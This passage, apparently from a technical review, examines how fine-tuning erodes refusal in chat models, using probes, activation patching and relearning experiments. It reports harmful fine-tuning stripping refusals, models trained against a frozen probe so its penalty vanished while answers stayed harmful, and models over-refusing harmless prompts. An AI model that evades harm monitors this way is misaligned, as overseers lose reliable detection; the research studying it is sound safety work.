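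*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes the clearest case of feature translation in real models. The researchers started with two chat models that answer harmful requests: a Llama 3 8B whose refusal they had removed, and Mistral 7B v0.1, which had no refusal training. They penalized each model whenever a frozen probe flagged its answers as harmful. The penalty soon fell to zero, but the answers stayed harmful. Hidden states for harmful and benign answers had shifted together until the average harmful answer lay on the benign side of the probe's boundary. The two groups were still about as easy to separate as before training. A refit probe's best AUROC stayed at 0.88 for Mistral and rose from 0.89 to 0.90 for Llama.

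Training here used a penalty from a probe, which directly rewarded shifting the hidden states. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning has no such penalty, so it is less clear how often it has the same effect.

Real changes can also be more complicated than a shift. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that frozen probes decayed to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. A linear map plus a shift, fitted without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the drift. A monitor that relies on an old probe may therefore need more than a new threshold.

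### What an untrained network can tell apart

A probe can detect harmful prompts in a network that has learned nothing. Before training, each token $x_i$ has a random vector $e(x_i)$. If the hidden state at the end of an $n$-token prompt is roughly the average of these vectors, then

$$w \cdot h + b \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot e(x_i) + b$$

Each token adds the same amount to the score in any context, so the probe is a bag-of-words classifier. It can do well whenever harmful and benign prompts use different words. Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular to each other, so training can set the weight of each common word almost independently.

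Checkpoints from the training of Olmo 3 7B show the effect. Researchers took harmful prompts in seven categories from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and harmless prompts from Alpaca, then scored them along the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. The AUROC was already very high near initialization. When a language model reworded the test prompts, the early AUROC fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy.

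Early in training, AUROC was near chance only when the benign prompts closely matched the harmful ones. These benign prompts kept the instruction structure of the harmful prompts, with the dangerous content replaced. With them, AUROC rose during training, as one would expect if the model was gradually learning about harm. When the benign prompts were also paraphrased, early AUROC was higher again, apparently because the probe could tell the two sets apart by sentence structure alone.

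The choice of datasets therefore matters a great deal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports that word frequencies alone separate AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, from Alpaca with a score of 0.992. For their probes, the researchers instead took both groups from a single dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where word frequencies still gave an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846. The frozen probes beat the word-based classifier in 67 of the 72 cases, though on the unseen Llama prompts the weakest probe scored only 0.824, compared with 0.813 for the classifier.

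Even if a probe clearly outperforms a classifier based on word frequencies, that does not prove the model represents harm. A word-frequency classifier trained on a few hundred prompts has to learn "explosive" and "bomb" separately, but a pretrained model gives the two words similar vectors. A probe on the model's hidden states can therefore generalize from one word to the other and outperform the classifier, even if it detects only the topic.

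Because of these shortcuts, a refit probe's failure is more informative about forgetting than its success. Fine-tuning doesn't change the words of the prompt, so a probe that relies on them may keep its score after the model has lost any deeper representation of harm. If a refit probe fails, the hidden states lack even the superficial differences in an easily readable form.

### Random labels and matched prompts

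Training a probe on meaningless labels can show how much it achieves through shortcuts. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. In their *control task*, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can only succeed by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

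A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Word identity seems easier to read from the first layer, and fine-tuning could change how easy it is to read in a chat model.

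The method needs adjustment for harmfulness probes, because they classify whole prompts and most test prompts never occur in training. With a random label for each prompt, every control probe would score near chance on new prompts, even if the real probe relied heavily on topic. The control labels must instead preserve the shortcut the probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success depends on the state's position in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

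For harmfulness, researchers could train a control probe on labels shuffled within each topic. If 80% of the chemistry prompts are harmful, a random 80% of them would carry the harmful label after shuffling. The control probe could still use the topic to predict the label, so the real probe would have to do better by separating the dangerous chemistry questions from the harmless ones.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out a weakness of control tasks. Success on random labels may not come from the probe alone, because the hidden states may already contain what the control task requires, such as the identity of each word. The paper's own probe scored 74% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. Similarly, a chat model represents topic, so a high score on a topic control would only mean that the real score needs to be compared with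 the control score, not that the probe is too powerful.

Matched prompt pairs remove a shortcut instead of measuring it. "How do I get into my neighbor's email account?" and "How do I get back into my own email account?" share a topic, a form and most of their words. A probe that ranks such pairs correctly, including pairs on topics it wasn't trained on, has to use something closer to harm itself. The pairs have to be written carefully, though. In the Olmo results, paraphrasing only one side brought a shortcut back.

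### Information that the model does not use

Even if a probe passes all these tests and the harm signal is real, the model may not use that signal. This is consistent with readout forgetting, in which the eroded model still has the information but no longer uses it. But a diagnosis of readout forgetting also requires that the *original* model used this information to refuse. If it didn't, the probe tracked a feature that did not drive refusal, and the features that did could be gone.

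Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a test of whether a model uses a property. They train a linear probe for it, remove the direction that the probe found, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. For a single direction $w$, the removal is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Then they check whether the model's behavior has changed. Any damage to the hidden states might hurt performance, so they also remove the same number of random directions for comparison. They test BERT, an early language model that predicts words in a text. The table shows the results when BERT can see the word it has to predict.

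| Elazar and colleagues: property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction, intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, but removing phrase boundaries did not lower it at all, even though a probe could detect them with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. BERT had the information at that layer but did not use it for this prediction. When the word was hidden, as it is in most of BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about 1 point, slightly more than removing random directions did. So the same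 information can be useless for one behavior and slightly useful for another. Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, but they had only six properties, too few to rule out even a fairly strong correlation.

For refusal, researchers would first test the original model. They would remove all linear information about harm from its activations at the end of the instruction, then count how often it refused harmful requests. If the model kept refusing, the probe had measured something that refusal didn't need. If refusals collapsed, and removing random directions had little effect, refusal depended on the information that was removed.

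In the steering experiments described earlier, adding a harmfulness direction made models refuse harmless prompts. This shows that models can respond to the direction, but not that their usual refusals depend on it. Arditi and colleagues stopped refusals by removing the refusal direction, which doesn't test whether refusals depend on the harmfulness direction. Where the two directions overlap, removing one also removes part of the other, so if removing the harmfulness direction sharply reduced refusals, the result would have to be checked at layers where the two are nearly perpendicular.

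The test is harder to run on the eroded model, which already refuses so little that removing the harm signal cannot reduce its refusals much. One could instead ask the model whether each instruction might cause harm and check whether removing the signal changes its answers. Tian and colleagues' models still refused most of the alarming but harmless questions after harmful fine-tuning, and it would be useful to know whether those refusals depend on the harm signal. If removing the signal changed neither behavior, the model would still contain the information without using it for either one.

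### The case for relying on probes

Most of these objections matter little for monitoring. A company that wants to detect dangerous prompts doesn't care whether the distinction came from safety training or pretraining, or whether the model uses it, as long as the probe works on the prompts that customers send. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* argues this for refit probes, which still detected harmful answers after the models had trained against a probe. An earlier version, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, reported that refit probes still worked at every layer. The later paper adds that some upper layers became harder to monitor when the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch after every training step.

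Its tests also show how much a monitor's score depends on the data. For Llama, refit probes scored 0.84 to 0.85 when harmful and benign examples came from the same dataset, and between 0.93 and 1.00 on three tests that combined different datasets. Noisier labels in the first dataset may explain some of the gap, but differences in topic and style between the harmful and benign examples probably made the mixed tests easier. A company that saw only the mixed scores could overestimate its monitor.

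Defenders of probes also have a good answer to the baseline objection when the question is why refusals stopped. Relative forgetting measures how much of safety training's contribution to the features survives, whereas readout forgetting requires only that the information needed for refusal survives, whatever its origin. If pretraining had already separated harmful from benign prompts, safety training may mostly have connected that distinction to refusal. A high AUROC in base models would then be consistent with erosion breaking that connection while leaving the features intact.

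That answer depends on which prompts are tested. Safety training may have added little on average but a lot on hard cases, such as requests whose harm is hidden by polite wording, and fine-tuning may have erased that addition. In that case, an AUROC over mostly easy prompts would barely fall. Researchers could check this by selecting prompts that a probe misclassifies in the base model but classifies correctly in the aligned one, confirming the improvement on a second sample, and testing the eroded model on those prompts.

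Refit probes can also detect real losses. In Dingeto's experiments, one training objective pulled hidden states toward an imperfect reconstruction of themselves. New probes then lost accuracy too, although the model predicted text as well as before. Hess, Jha and colleagues, who criticize naive probing, still use refit probes to judge representations in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation* (2026), but they compare those representations with those of an ensemble that stores a copy of the network after every stage of training and so forgets nothing.

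A sound study of eroded refusal would give its probes similar points of comparison, all on the same prompts.

| Comparison | What a similar score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | The probe may only detect vocabulary |
| Untrained network | The wording or format of the prompts gives the answer away |
| Labels shuffled within each topic | The probe detects topic and little else |
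| Base model | The remaining distinction may come from pretraining |
| Base model after the same harmful fine-tuning | Little that is specific to post-training remains |

The prompts should be matched pairs, with separate sets for fitting the probe, setting its threshold and testing it, and the test set should include some topics absent from the fitting data. Reporting AUROC and accuracy at a fixed threshold for both a frozen and a refit probe would separate a shifted signal from a lost one. The removal test on the original model should come first, because a signal that refusal never depended on can't explain the loss of refusal. Patching, which *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* used alongside its probes, tests whether the eroded model can still refuse when it receives the original hidden states.

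## What has to be restored to bring refusal back?

To test whether a model that has stopped refusing could still refuse, researchers restore part of what it had before fine-tuning and count its refusals. A probe can detect harm in the model's hidden states, but it doesn't test this ability. Researchers have restored complete hidden states, single directions within them, and the opening words of a refusal. They have also retrained eroded models on a few examples. Each method can bring back at least some refusals, but the results conflict on which layers fine-tuning damaged.

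### Swapping hidden states between two models

Activation patching carries out the swap test from the earlier worked example in a real network. The original and the fine-tuned model have the same layers with the same number of features in each, so a hidden state from one fits into the other. Researchers run both models on the same harmful prompt and pause the fine-tuned one after layer $\ell$. They overwrite its hidden states with those of the original and let it continue. In the earlier notation, with a prime for the fine-tuned model, the answer then comes from

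$$R'_\ell\big(\Phi_\ell(x)\big) \quad \text{instead of} \quad R'_\ell\big(\Phi'_\ell(x)\big)$$

If the model now refuses, its altered upper layers still work. If it keeps answering, they either have a fault of their own or, as in the worked example, have changed in step with the lower layers.

The formula assumes that the patch covers every token position. A patch at one position is harder to interpret because attention in later layers still reads the other positions, whose hidden states come from the fine-tuned model. Suppose the last token of the instruction carries the harm signal, and fine-tuning damages that signal in layer 8. Attention copies the signal to the last token of the prompt in layer 12, and all later layers work as before. Patching every position restores refusal from layer 8 onward. Patching only the prompt's last token has no effect before layer 12, because attention in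 layer 12 still copies the damaged signal into the patched hidden state. If attention instead copies the signal gradually over many layers, the effect of a one-position patch also grows gradually with depth, and damage in an early layer can be mistaken for damage in later ones.

### The last layer after benign fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues used one-position patches to study benign fine-tuning. They first strengthened the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, which brought its ASR to 0%. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the ASR to 59.6% and lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.1% to 47.2%, so the damage went well beyond refusal.

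One common explanation blames a few training examples whose gradients conflict with safety. The team tested it by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, and the ASR still rose above 52% in every version of the Llama model they tried. They therefore looked for the cause in the model's own geometry. For each weight matrix, they computed the gradient $g_i$ of the log-probability of a fixed refusal to harmful prompt $i$. The *empirical Fisher matrix* averages the outer products of these gradients over $N$ prompts, and its largest eigenvalue is the *sharpness*:

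$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}, \qquad \text{sharpness} = \lambda_{\max}(\hat F) = \max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (v \cdot g_i)^2$$

Sharpness is high when a small change to the weights in some direction $v$ would strongly change the probability of the refusals. After the 100 Alpaca examples, the sharpness of the last feed-forward block's output matrix rose 11.2-fold, while sharpness in the middle layers kept falling. As a control, the team took the same measurement on a model trained on science questions, with correct answers in place of refusals. Its sharpness in the last layer rose only 1.2-fold. They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a late pathway that routes harmful requests to refusals.

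Part of this rise has a simpler explanation. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - P(t)$. The square of that gradient is 0.0001 when a model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.99, and 0.81 when the probability falls to 0.1. Sharpness measured on fixed refusals therefore tends to rise whenever a model stops refusing, whatever the cause. This could also explain why the extra safety training had lowered sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. It doesn't explain why only the late layers became sharper after fine-tuning, so the location of the rise is still informative.

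The timing also casts doubt on the idea that high curvature caused the loss of refusals. Guo and colleagues argue that high curvature allows small updates to disrupt refusal. But they measured low curvature when fine-tuning began, so the model should have tolerated small updates at that point. The high curvature in the last layer may be a result of the lost refusals.

The team then used the logit lens to follow the model's answer through the layers. At the position where the answer starts, they computed a margin

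$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in \mathcal{R}} z_{\ell,t} - \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_{\ell,t}$$

where $z_{\ell,t}$ is the logit of token $t$ decoded from layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ are lists of tokens that signal refusal and compliance. Before fine-tuning, the margin turned positive near the output. Afterwards, the refusal logit still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logit rose earlier and further, so the margin never became positive. This resembles the identity-shifted Llama-2 model described earlier, in which the last layers boosted compliant openings until they outweighed the refusal signal. In that model and its counterpart trained on harmful answers, Leong and colleagues found that the last feed-forward block contributed most to the change in the first token.

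The published margins cover only harmful prompts. If the refusal logit rises just as much for harmless prompts, such as a request for a cake recipe, the rise doesn't depend on harm and doesn't show that safety information survived.

### Why the last patch almost has to work

To test causes, Guo and colleagues patched the hidden state at the first position of the answer, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the lost margin came back:

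$$\text{effect}(\ell) = \frac{m^{(\ell)} - m_{\text{eroded}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{eroded}}}$$

Here all margins are measured at the output, and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the margin after patching layer $\ell$. An effect of 1 means the patch restored the whole difference. The effect grew with depth and reached 96.9% at the final layer. The reverse patch, from the eroded model into the original, made the original's margin negative. The team takes this as evidence that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

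The 96.9% recovery is very weak evidence of where the damage was, because the logits at a position depend only on the final hidden state there, the last rescaling and the unembedding matrix. If fine-tuning had not changed the rescaling or the matrix, the patch would have restored exactly 100%, whichever earlier layers were damaged. The missing 3.1% shows only that changes to these two components had little effect on the margin. If the dividing layer is the last one, nearly all of the loss is in the representation.

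The earlier patches are the informative ones, because they leave the eroded upper layers in place. Their weak effects suggest that those layers contribute to the failure. But each patch covered a single position, so damage to other tokens could also have weakened the effects, as in the example with layers 8 and 12. That explanation is less convincing for an effect that becomes dominant only at the final layer, because, at least in Llama-2, information about harm had reached the last token of the prompt by about the middle of the network. Patching all positions in the same model would show how much of the damage lies in the late layers.

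The margin also covers only the first token of the answer, and an answer that is likely to begin with a refusal can still end in harmful content, as in Tian and colleagues' coding model.

### The middle layers after harmful fine-tuning

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which took its refusal rate from above 90% to zero. They then ran the original and eroded models side by side and patched one layer at every position, replacing the eroded model's hidden states with the original's for the whole prompt and for each new token of the answer. Both models received each token that the patched model chose. The score was the share of complete answers that were coherent refusals.

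Refusal returned abruptly between layers 12 and 15 (counting from 0). Inserting the original model's hidden states into the fine-tuned model after layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful prompts. Inserting them after layer 15 restored it on 77% to 91%, depending on the training run, even though fine-tuning had also changed the later layers. The *transition depth* is the first tested layer where refusal reaches half of what a last-layer patch achieves. Across six models, it was between 47% and 81% of the way through the network. In Llama, it was shallower, at about layer 12, after fine-tuning on only five harmful examples.

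Patching clean hidden states into Llama after layer 15 restores refusal, so the changes above that layer don't remove it by themselves. Patching after layer 12 doesn't restore it, so the changes in layers 13 to 15 matter, at least in combination with those above them. Layers 0 to 12 may be damaged too, but either patch overwrites their output and hides any fault there. The researchers therefore describe single-layer patching as bounding the damage only from above.

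In the control, the inserted hidden states came from the original model's run on a different prompt. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the patched model refused, with ranges over three training runs.

| *Refusal Localizes*: source of the clean hidden states | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt | 15–75% | 90–95% | 95–97% | 93–95% |
| Another harmful prompt | 15–47% | 47–55% | 47–57% | 90–95% |
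| A harmless prompt | 5–10% | 0–7% | 0–3% | 0% |

Patching in hidden states from harmless prompts restored almost no refusals, so the patch didn't work merely by disturbing the model. At layer 27, states from any harmful prompt restored refusal about as well as states from the matching prompt. By that depth, the states seem to encode a decision to refuse that no longer depends on the specific request, so patching them in supplies the decision directly.

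It is less clear what the patch supplies at layers 14 and 18. The original model refuses most harmful prompts, so its hidden states there may carry a harm signal, a refusal signal or both. Researchers could separate the two with harmless prompts that the original model refuses by mistake. If hidden states from those prompts also restored refusal, the patch would be supplying a refusal signal.

Other evidence supports this. The frozen probes described earlier still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in Llama's layers 9 and 14, so information about harm was probably available where the patch became necessary. In the steering experiments on the related Llama-3, refusal was easiest to trigger at layers 9 to 11. Harmful fine-tuning may therefore have left harm recognizable but broken the step, around the middle of the network, that converts it into a refusal signal. However, a probe can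 succeed even if training has disturbed the harm signal, so these results don't prove that the signal the model relied on was intact.

### Two experiments, three verdicts

Both studies patched versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but little else was the same.

| | Guo and colleagues | *Refusal Localizes* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Instruct model with extra refusal training | Instruct model as released |
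| Fine-tuning data | 100 benign examples | 100 harmful examples |
| Weights trained | All | Small LoRA corrections to attention |
| Positions patched | First position of the answer | Every position |
| Measure | Margin at the first token | Complete refusals |
| Where the patch works | Increasingly with depth, mostly at the last layer | From about layer 15 |

The difference in training data could explain the conflict. Benign examples contain no harmful requests and may mainly teach the model to open every answer helpfully, which the last layers could learn on their own. Harmful examples directly train the model to respond differently to harmful requests. But the difference in patching could also explain the conflict, and these results are not enough to separate the two explanations. A fair comparison would apply the same patch to two copies of one model, one with refusal eroded by benign data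 and the other by harmful data.

Even with the same weights and patching results, the diagnosis depends on which layer is chosen as the border between representation and readout. In the Llama model trained on harmful examples, if the border is layer 15, the eroded readout still works when it receives the original representation, so the fault lies in the representation. If the border is layer 12, the readout fails even with the original representation, so the readout has a fault of its own.

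The location of the damage can also change. Freezing Llama's layers 0 to 17 during a repeat of the harmful fine-tuning protected the region where refusal had previously broken, but the model still stopped refusing. Inserting the original hidden states now restored refusal only from layer 27 or 28, and inserting them at layers 18 to 24 had almost no effect. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left the transition at layer 15. In the other five models, the transition after freezing was also above the frozen layers.

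This result is unusually clear evidence for readout forgetting. Because layers 0 to 17 were frozen, their hidden states are identical in both models for any given text, so no probe at those layers could detect a change. The model still had every feature it needed at layer 17, but it didn't refuse. However, the experiment shows only that this can happen when researchers freeze those layers. Without the freeze, training on the same data broke refusal at lower layers, where the frozen probes' thresholds were badly misplaced.

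The same researchers confirmed the new location by patching in the opposite direction, inserting hidden states from the model with frozen lower layers into the original model. At layers 28 to 31, this cut the original model's refusal rate from above 90% to zero. Hidden states from a model fine-tuned on benign data with the same training schedule lowered it only to between 70% and 85%. So the harmful data had a specific effect on the late layers, beyond the small effect that any fine-tuning might have.

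### Is one direction enough?

A full patch replaces thousands of numbers per token, and most of them probably have nothing to do with refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* also describes a smaller repair. The researchers collected the differences between original and eroded hidden states in a matrix $D$, with one column for each hidden state, and found the direction $u_1$ that accounts for most of its energy. Then they split the patch into two parts:

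$$D = u_1 u_1^{\top} D + \big(D - u_1 u_1^{\top} D\big)$$

The first part restores the hidden states along a single direction, and the second restores everything else. The table shows the resulting refusal rates on 40 harmful prompts, each from a single training run.

| *Refusal Localizes*: model and layer | Full patch | One direction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 of 32 | 93% | 0% | 10% |
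| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 26 of 32 | 95% | 0% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, longer training, layer 18 of 32 | 90% | 35% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, longer training, layer 26 of 32 | 95% | 3% | 68% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, layer 40 of 48 | 85% | 17% | 3% |
| OLMo-2-13B, layer 17 of 40 | 93% | 82% | 5% |
| OLMo-2-13B, layer 22 of 40 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In OLMo, fine-tuning had disturbed refusal almost entirely along one direction. In Yi, and in Llama at most of the layers tested, neither the direction with the most energy nor the rest of the patch restored half as many refusals as the full patch, so restoring refusal mostly required both. At layer 26 of the Llama model with longer training, though, everything except that direction restored 68% of refusals on its own. The direction with the most energy is the one along which the hidden states moved furthest, and a different direction might have worked better. Arditi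 and colleagues' result that removing one direction stops refusal therefore doesn't imply that putting one direction back will restart it.

The researchers also tried adding the original model's refusal direction to the hidden states of eroded models. Their best setting for Llama raised the refusal rate to 37%, compared with 92% in the original model. One setting for a Qwen model raised it to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of harmless prompts, while the original had refused none.

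Adding a direction worked better in the steering experiment described earlier, from the appendix of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. There, a direction computed from an eroded model's hidden states caused refusals of harmless prompts at a high rate. The appendix doesn't specify which model was steered, and the implication for the readout depends on that. If it was the eroded model, the layers above the steered one could still turn a strong enough signal into a refusal. If it was the original model, the experiment shows only that the two groups of hidden states in the eroded model still differ along something like the old refusal direction.

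Leong and colleagues expected steering to be less effective in eroded models because the upper layers override signals from the lower layers. The patching results suggest that whether this happens depends on the fine-tuning. In Llama, the upper layers still responded to a clean signal from layer 15 after ordinary harmful training, but overrode it after training with frozen lower layers.

### Starting the answer with an apology

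Researchers can also write the start of the refusal themselves, without editing the hidden states. They give the model the harmful request and the first words of an answer, such as "I'm sorry", and the model continues from there. If fine-tuning changed only how the model opens its answer, this should be enough to bring back the rest of the refusal.

Guo and colleagues tested such a prefix on two Llama models after fine-tuning them on 100 Alpaca examples. They had first strengthened one model's refusals with 256 examples and the other's with about 10,000. The prefix lowered the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the first model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the second. They argue that the models must have kept their safety-relevant representations, since a fixed prefix contains no knowledge about safety.

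Refusal prefixes seemed much less effective in Llama-2 after harmful or identity-shifting fine-tuning. Leong and colleagues cut the original model's refusals to various lengths and used them as prefixes for the eroded models' responses. Even with a 50-token prefix, the eroded models produced unsafe content about half as often as they did without one. Longer prefixes didn't solve the problem, and a system prompt asking for safe behavior helped only a little. The identity-shifted model was worse at completing refusals than the harmfully fine-tuned one, although its harm signal, measured with probes, was almost unchanged.

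The two studies disagree less than their headline numbers suggest, because Leong and colleagues report a ratio. When its result is also calculated as a ratio, the first Llama-3.1 model kept 41% of its unsafe answers with the prefix, close to Leong and colleagues' figure. Only the model trained on 10,000 refusal examples differs much, at 4%. Training on so many complete refusals may have made their later parts harder to erode.

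A prefix test also needs a comparison with harmless requests, which Guo and colleagues don't report. A refusal naturally follows "I'm sorry" for almost any request, so a language model could produce one from word patterns alone. If the eroded model also refuses to give a cake recipe after this prefix, the prefix has restored the style of a refusal without drawing on any information about harm. If the model gives the recipe but refuses the harmful request, it must still be distinguishing the two.

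### Ten examples to relearn refusal

Ordinary training on a few safety examples can restore refusal. After training on 100 Alpaca examples had eroded refusal in their models, Guo and colleagues trained them on 10 safety examples, and the attack success rate returned to 0% in both the Llama and Qwen families. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, had found the same kind of reversal in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on ten identity-shifting examples lowered the model's safety score on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. They then trained it for ten passes on ten other harmful requests, paired with refusals from the original model, and the score rose to about 99%. They call such a loss *spurious forgetting* because, in their view, the model keeps its knowledge but loses its *task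 alignment*, the ability to apply that knowledge to the task.

Their best evidence for this idea comes from a different experiment, in which they invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes, including a birthday, a university and an employer. A small model first read statements about 100,000 of them and then learned to answer questions about them. When it began learning about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. The researchers then retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% when they did this after the first 150 steps, and to 96% when they did it at the end of the new training.

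One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the retraining couldn't have taught the model the answers on the test, and they must already have been in its weights. The experiment also separates quick apparent forgetting from the small real loss that accumulates later.

We can't draw the same inference about refusal. On a test made up only of harmful requests, a model can score 100% by learning to decline everything, and ten examples may be enough to teach it that. Zheng and colleagues defined safety as the share of harmful requests that did not elicit an unsafe answer, so a model that declined everything would have looked fully repaired.

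Guo and colleagues checked for side effects using MMLU and two other tests with fixed answer options. Such tests usually compare the probabilities of the options, so they wouldn't reveal a model that refuses every open question. A possible side effect did appear on one of the three, BoolQ, which uses yes-or-no questions. The Llama model with 10,000 refusal examples fell from 66.5% to 55.8% after its repair, and the matching Qwen model fell from 78.6% to 65.5%. The models may have learned to lean toward "no", although other versions showed no such drop. Harmless requests that sound alarming would have tested more directly for excessive refusal.

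Zheng and colleagues also disagree with the patching studies about where the loss occurs, attributing it to the bottom layers. When they froze the lowest six layers of Llama-2 during identity-shifting training, the model answered 1.2% of harmful requests unsafely, compared with 99.8% without freezing. In the experiments on Llama-3.1, freezing three times as many layers failed to preserve refusal. The amount and kind of training data probably matter, since the Llama-2 study used ten examples without harmful content and the Llama-3.1 study used a hundred harmful ones. Freezing also helped in the Llama-3.1 study when there were only a few harmful examples.

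*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) builds on this work and attributes quick recovery to task alignment that reaches only the first few tokens of the answer. On that account, training the output layers alone can repair the model. A successful repair would not prove that the damage was in the output layers, because changing them can compensate for a fault in earlier layers.

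### Does fast relearning prove survival?

The argument from relearning compares the ten examples of the repair with the thousands used in safety training. That is the wrong comparison, because developers use thousands of examples to cover rare kinds of harm, resist adversarial prompts and avoid refusing harmless requests. Nobody needs that many to make a model decline blunt requests for a bomb. The relevant baseline is the number of examples that a model without any safety training would need to reach the same score:

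$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{eroded}}}{n_{\text{never aligned}}}$$

If the eroded model needs 10 examples to relearn refusal and the never-aligned model needs 1,000, earlier safety training has cut the number of examples needed by 99%. If the never-aligned model needs only 12, the reduction is 17%, and fast relearning is little evidence of what survived. Guo and colleagues did not run this comparison with a never-aligned model, and Zheng and colleagues do not describe one for refusal.

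The never-aligned model might well learn quickly. Probes on base models separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as probes on their aligned versions, so ten examples might be enough to teach the model to refuse using a distinction it had already learned in pretraining. In that case the repair would still depend on surviving features, but those features would come mostly from pretraining rather than safety training.

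Another useful control would be to train the model on a rule that no developer taught it, such as refusing questions about gardening. If the model also learns that rule from ten examples, fast learning mainly shows that it can easily learn to refuse any topic it recognizes.

The large losses of general ability under full fine-tuning make the baseline even more important. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, the MMLU scores of the two strengthened Llama models had fallen to 30.6% and 27.6%, where guessing gives about 25%. After 50 safety examples had restored their refusals, they scored 32.7% and 28.1%. Refusal therefore came back in models that could still barely pass for better than chance on general knowledge. Perhaps the features behind refusal survived damage that ruined much else, but it is at least as plausible that even a badly damaged model can learn to decline. (An MMLU score near chance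 doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either, for the same reason that lost refusals don't prove lost features.)

The LoRA runs are easier to interpret, because the same two models kept MMLU scores of 64.5% and 63.2% after 5,000 examples while their ASR rose to 58.8% and 31.2%. A relearning experiment should start from models like these. As with the invented birthdays, it could also test something that the repair examples don't teach. For instance, researchers could repair the model using only malware requests, which it should refuse, and harmless programming questions, which it should answer, then test it on requests about poisons and similarly worded harmless chemistry questions. If the repaired model refused the poison requests and answered the chemistry questions, and a never-aligned model with the same training did not, the difference would have to come from safety training that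 the erosion had left in place.

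## Why would behavior change before features do?

In most of the chat models described so far, refusals disappeared within a few hundred training examples, while probes could still detect harm in the hidden states. In theory, this order is expected because a small, consistent adjustment to how a network uses its features can change its output, while the features themselves may last much longer if the new training data don't push them in any particular direction.

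### One training step on fixed features

Suppose that training leaves the features $\phi(x)$ of every prompt $x$ unchanged and adjusts only a readout matrix $W$. The logits and probabilities for the next token are

$$z(x) = W\phi(x), \qquad p(x) = \text{softmax}(z(x))$$

Let $q(x)$ be the distribution of next tokens in the new training data. Training minimizes the cross-entropy $L = -\sum_t q_t \log p_t$, whose derivative with respect to the logits is $p - q$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the readout by

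$$\Delta W = \eta\,\big(q(x) - p(x)\big)\,\phi(x)^{\top}$$

The size of the step depends on the difference between the new and old output distributions. If the model already writes what the data contain, nothing changes. For another prompt $x'$, which need not appear in the data, the logits change by

$$\Delta z(x') = \eta\,\big(q(x) - p(x)\big)\,\big(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')\big)$$

This is the fixed-feature model of Ramasesh and colleagues with the softmax gradient substituted in. The training prompt determines which tokens' logits rise or fall, and the overlap between the two prompts' features determines how much of that change carries over to the other prompt.

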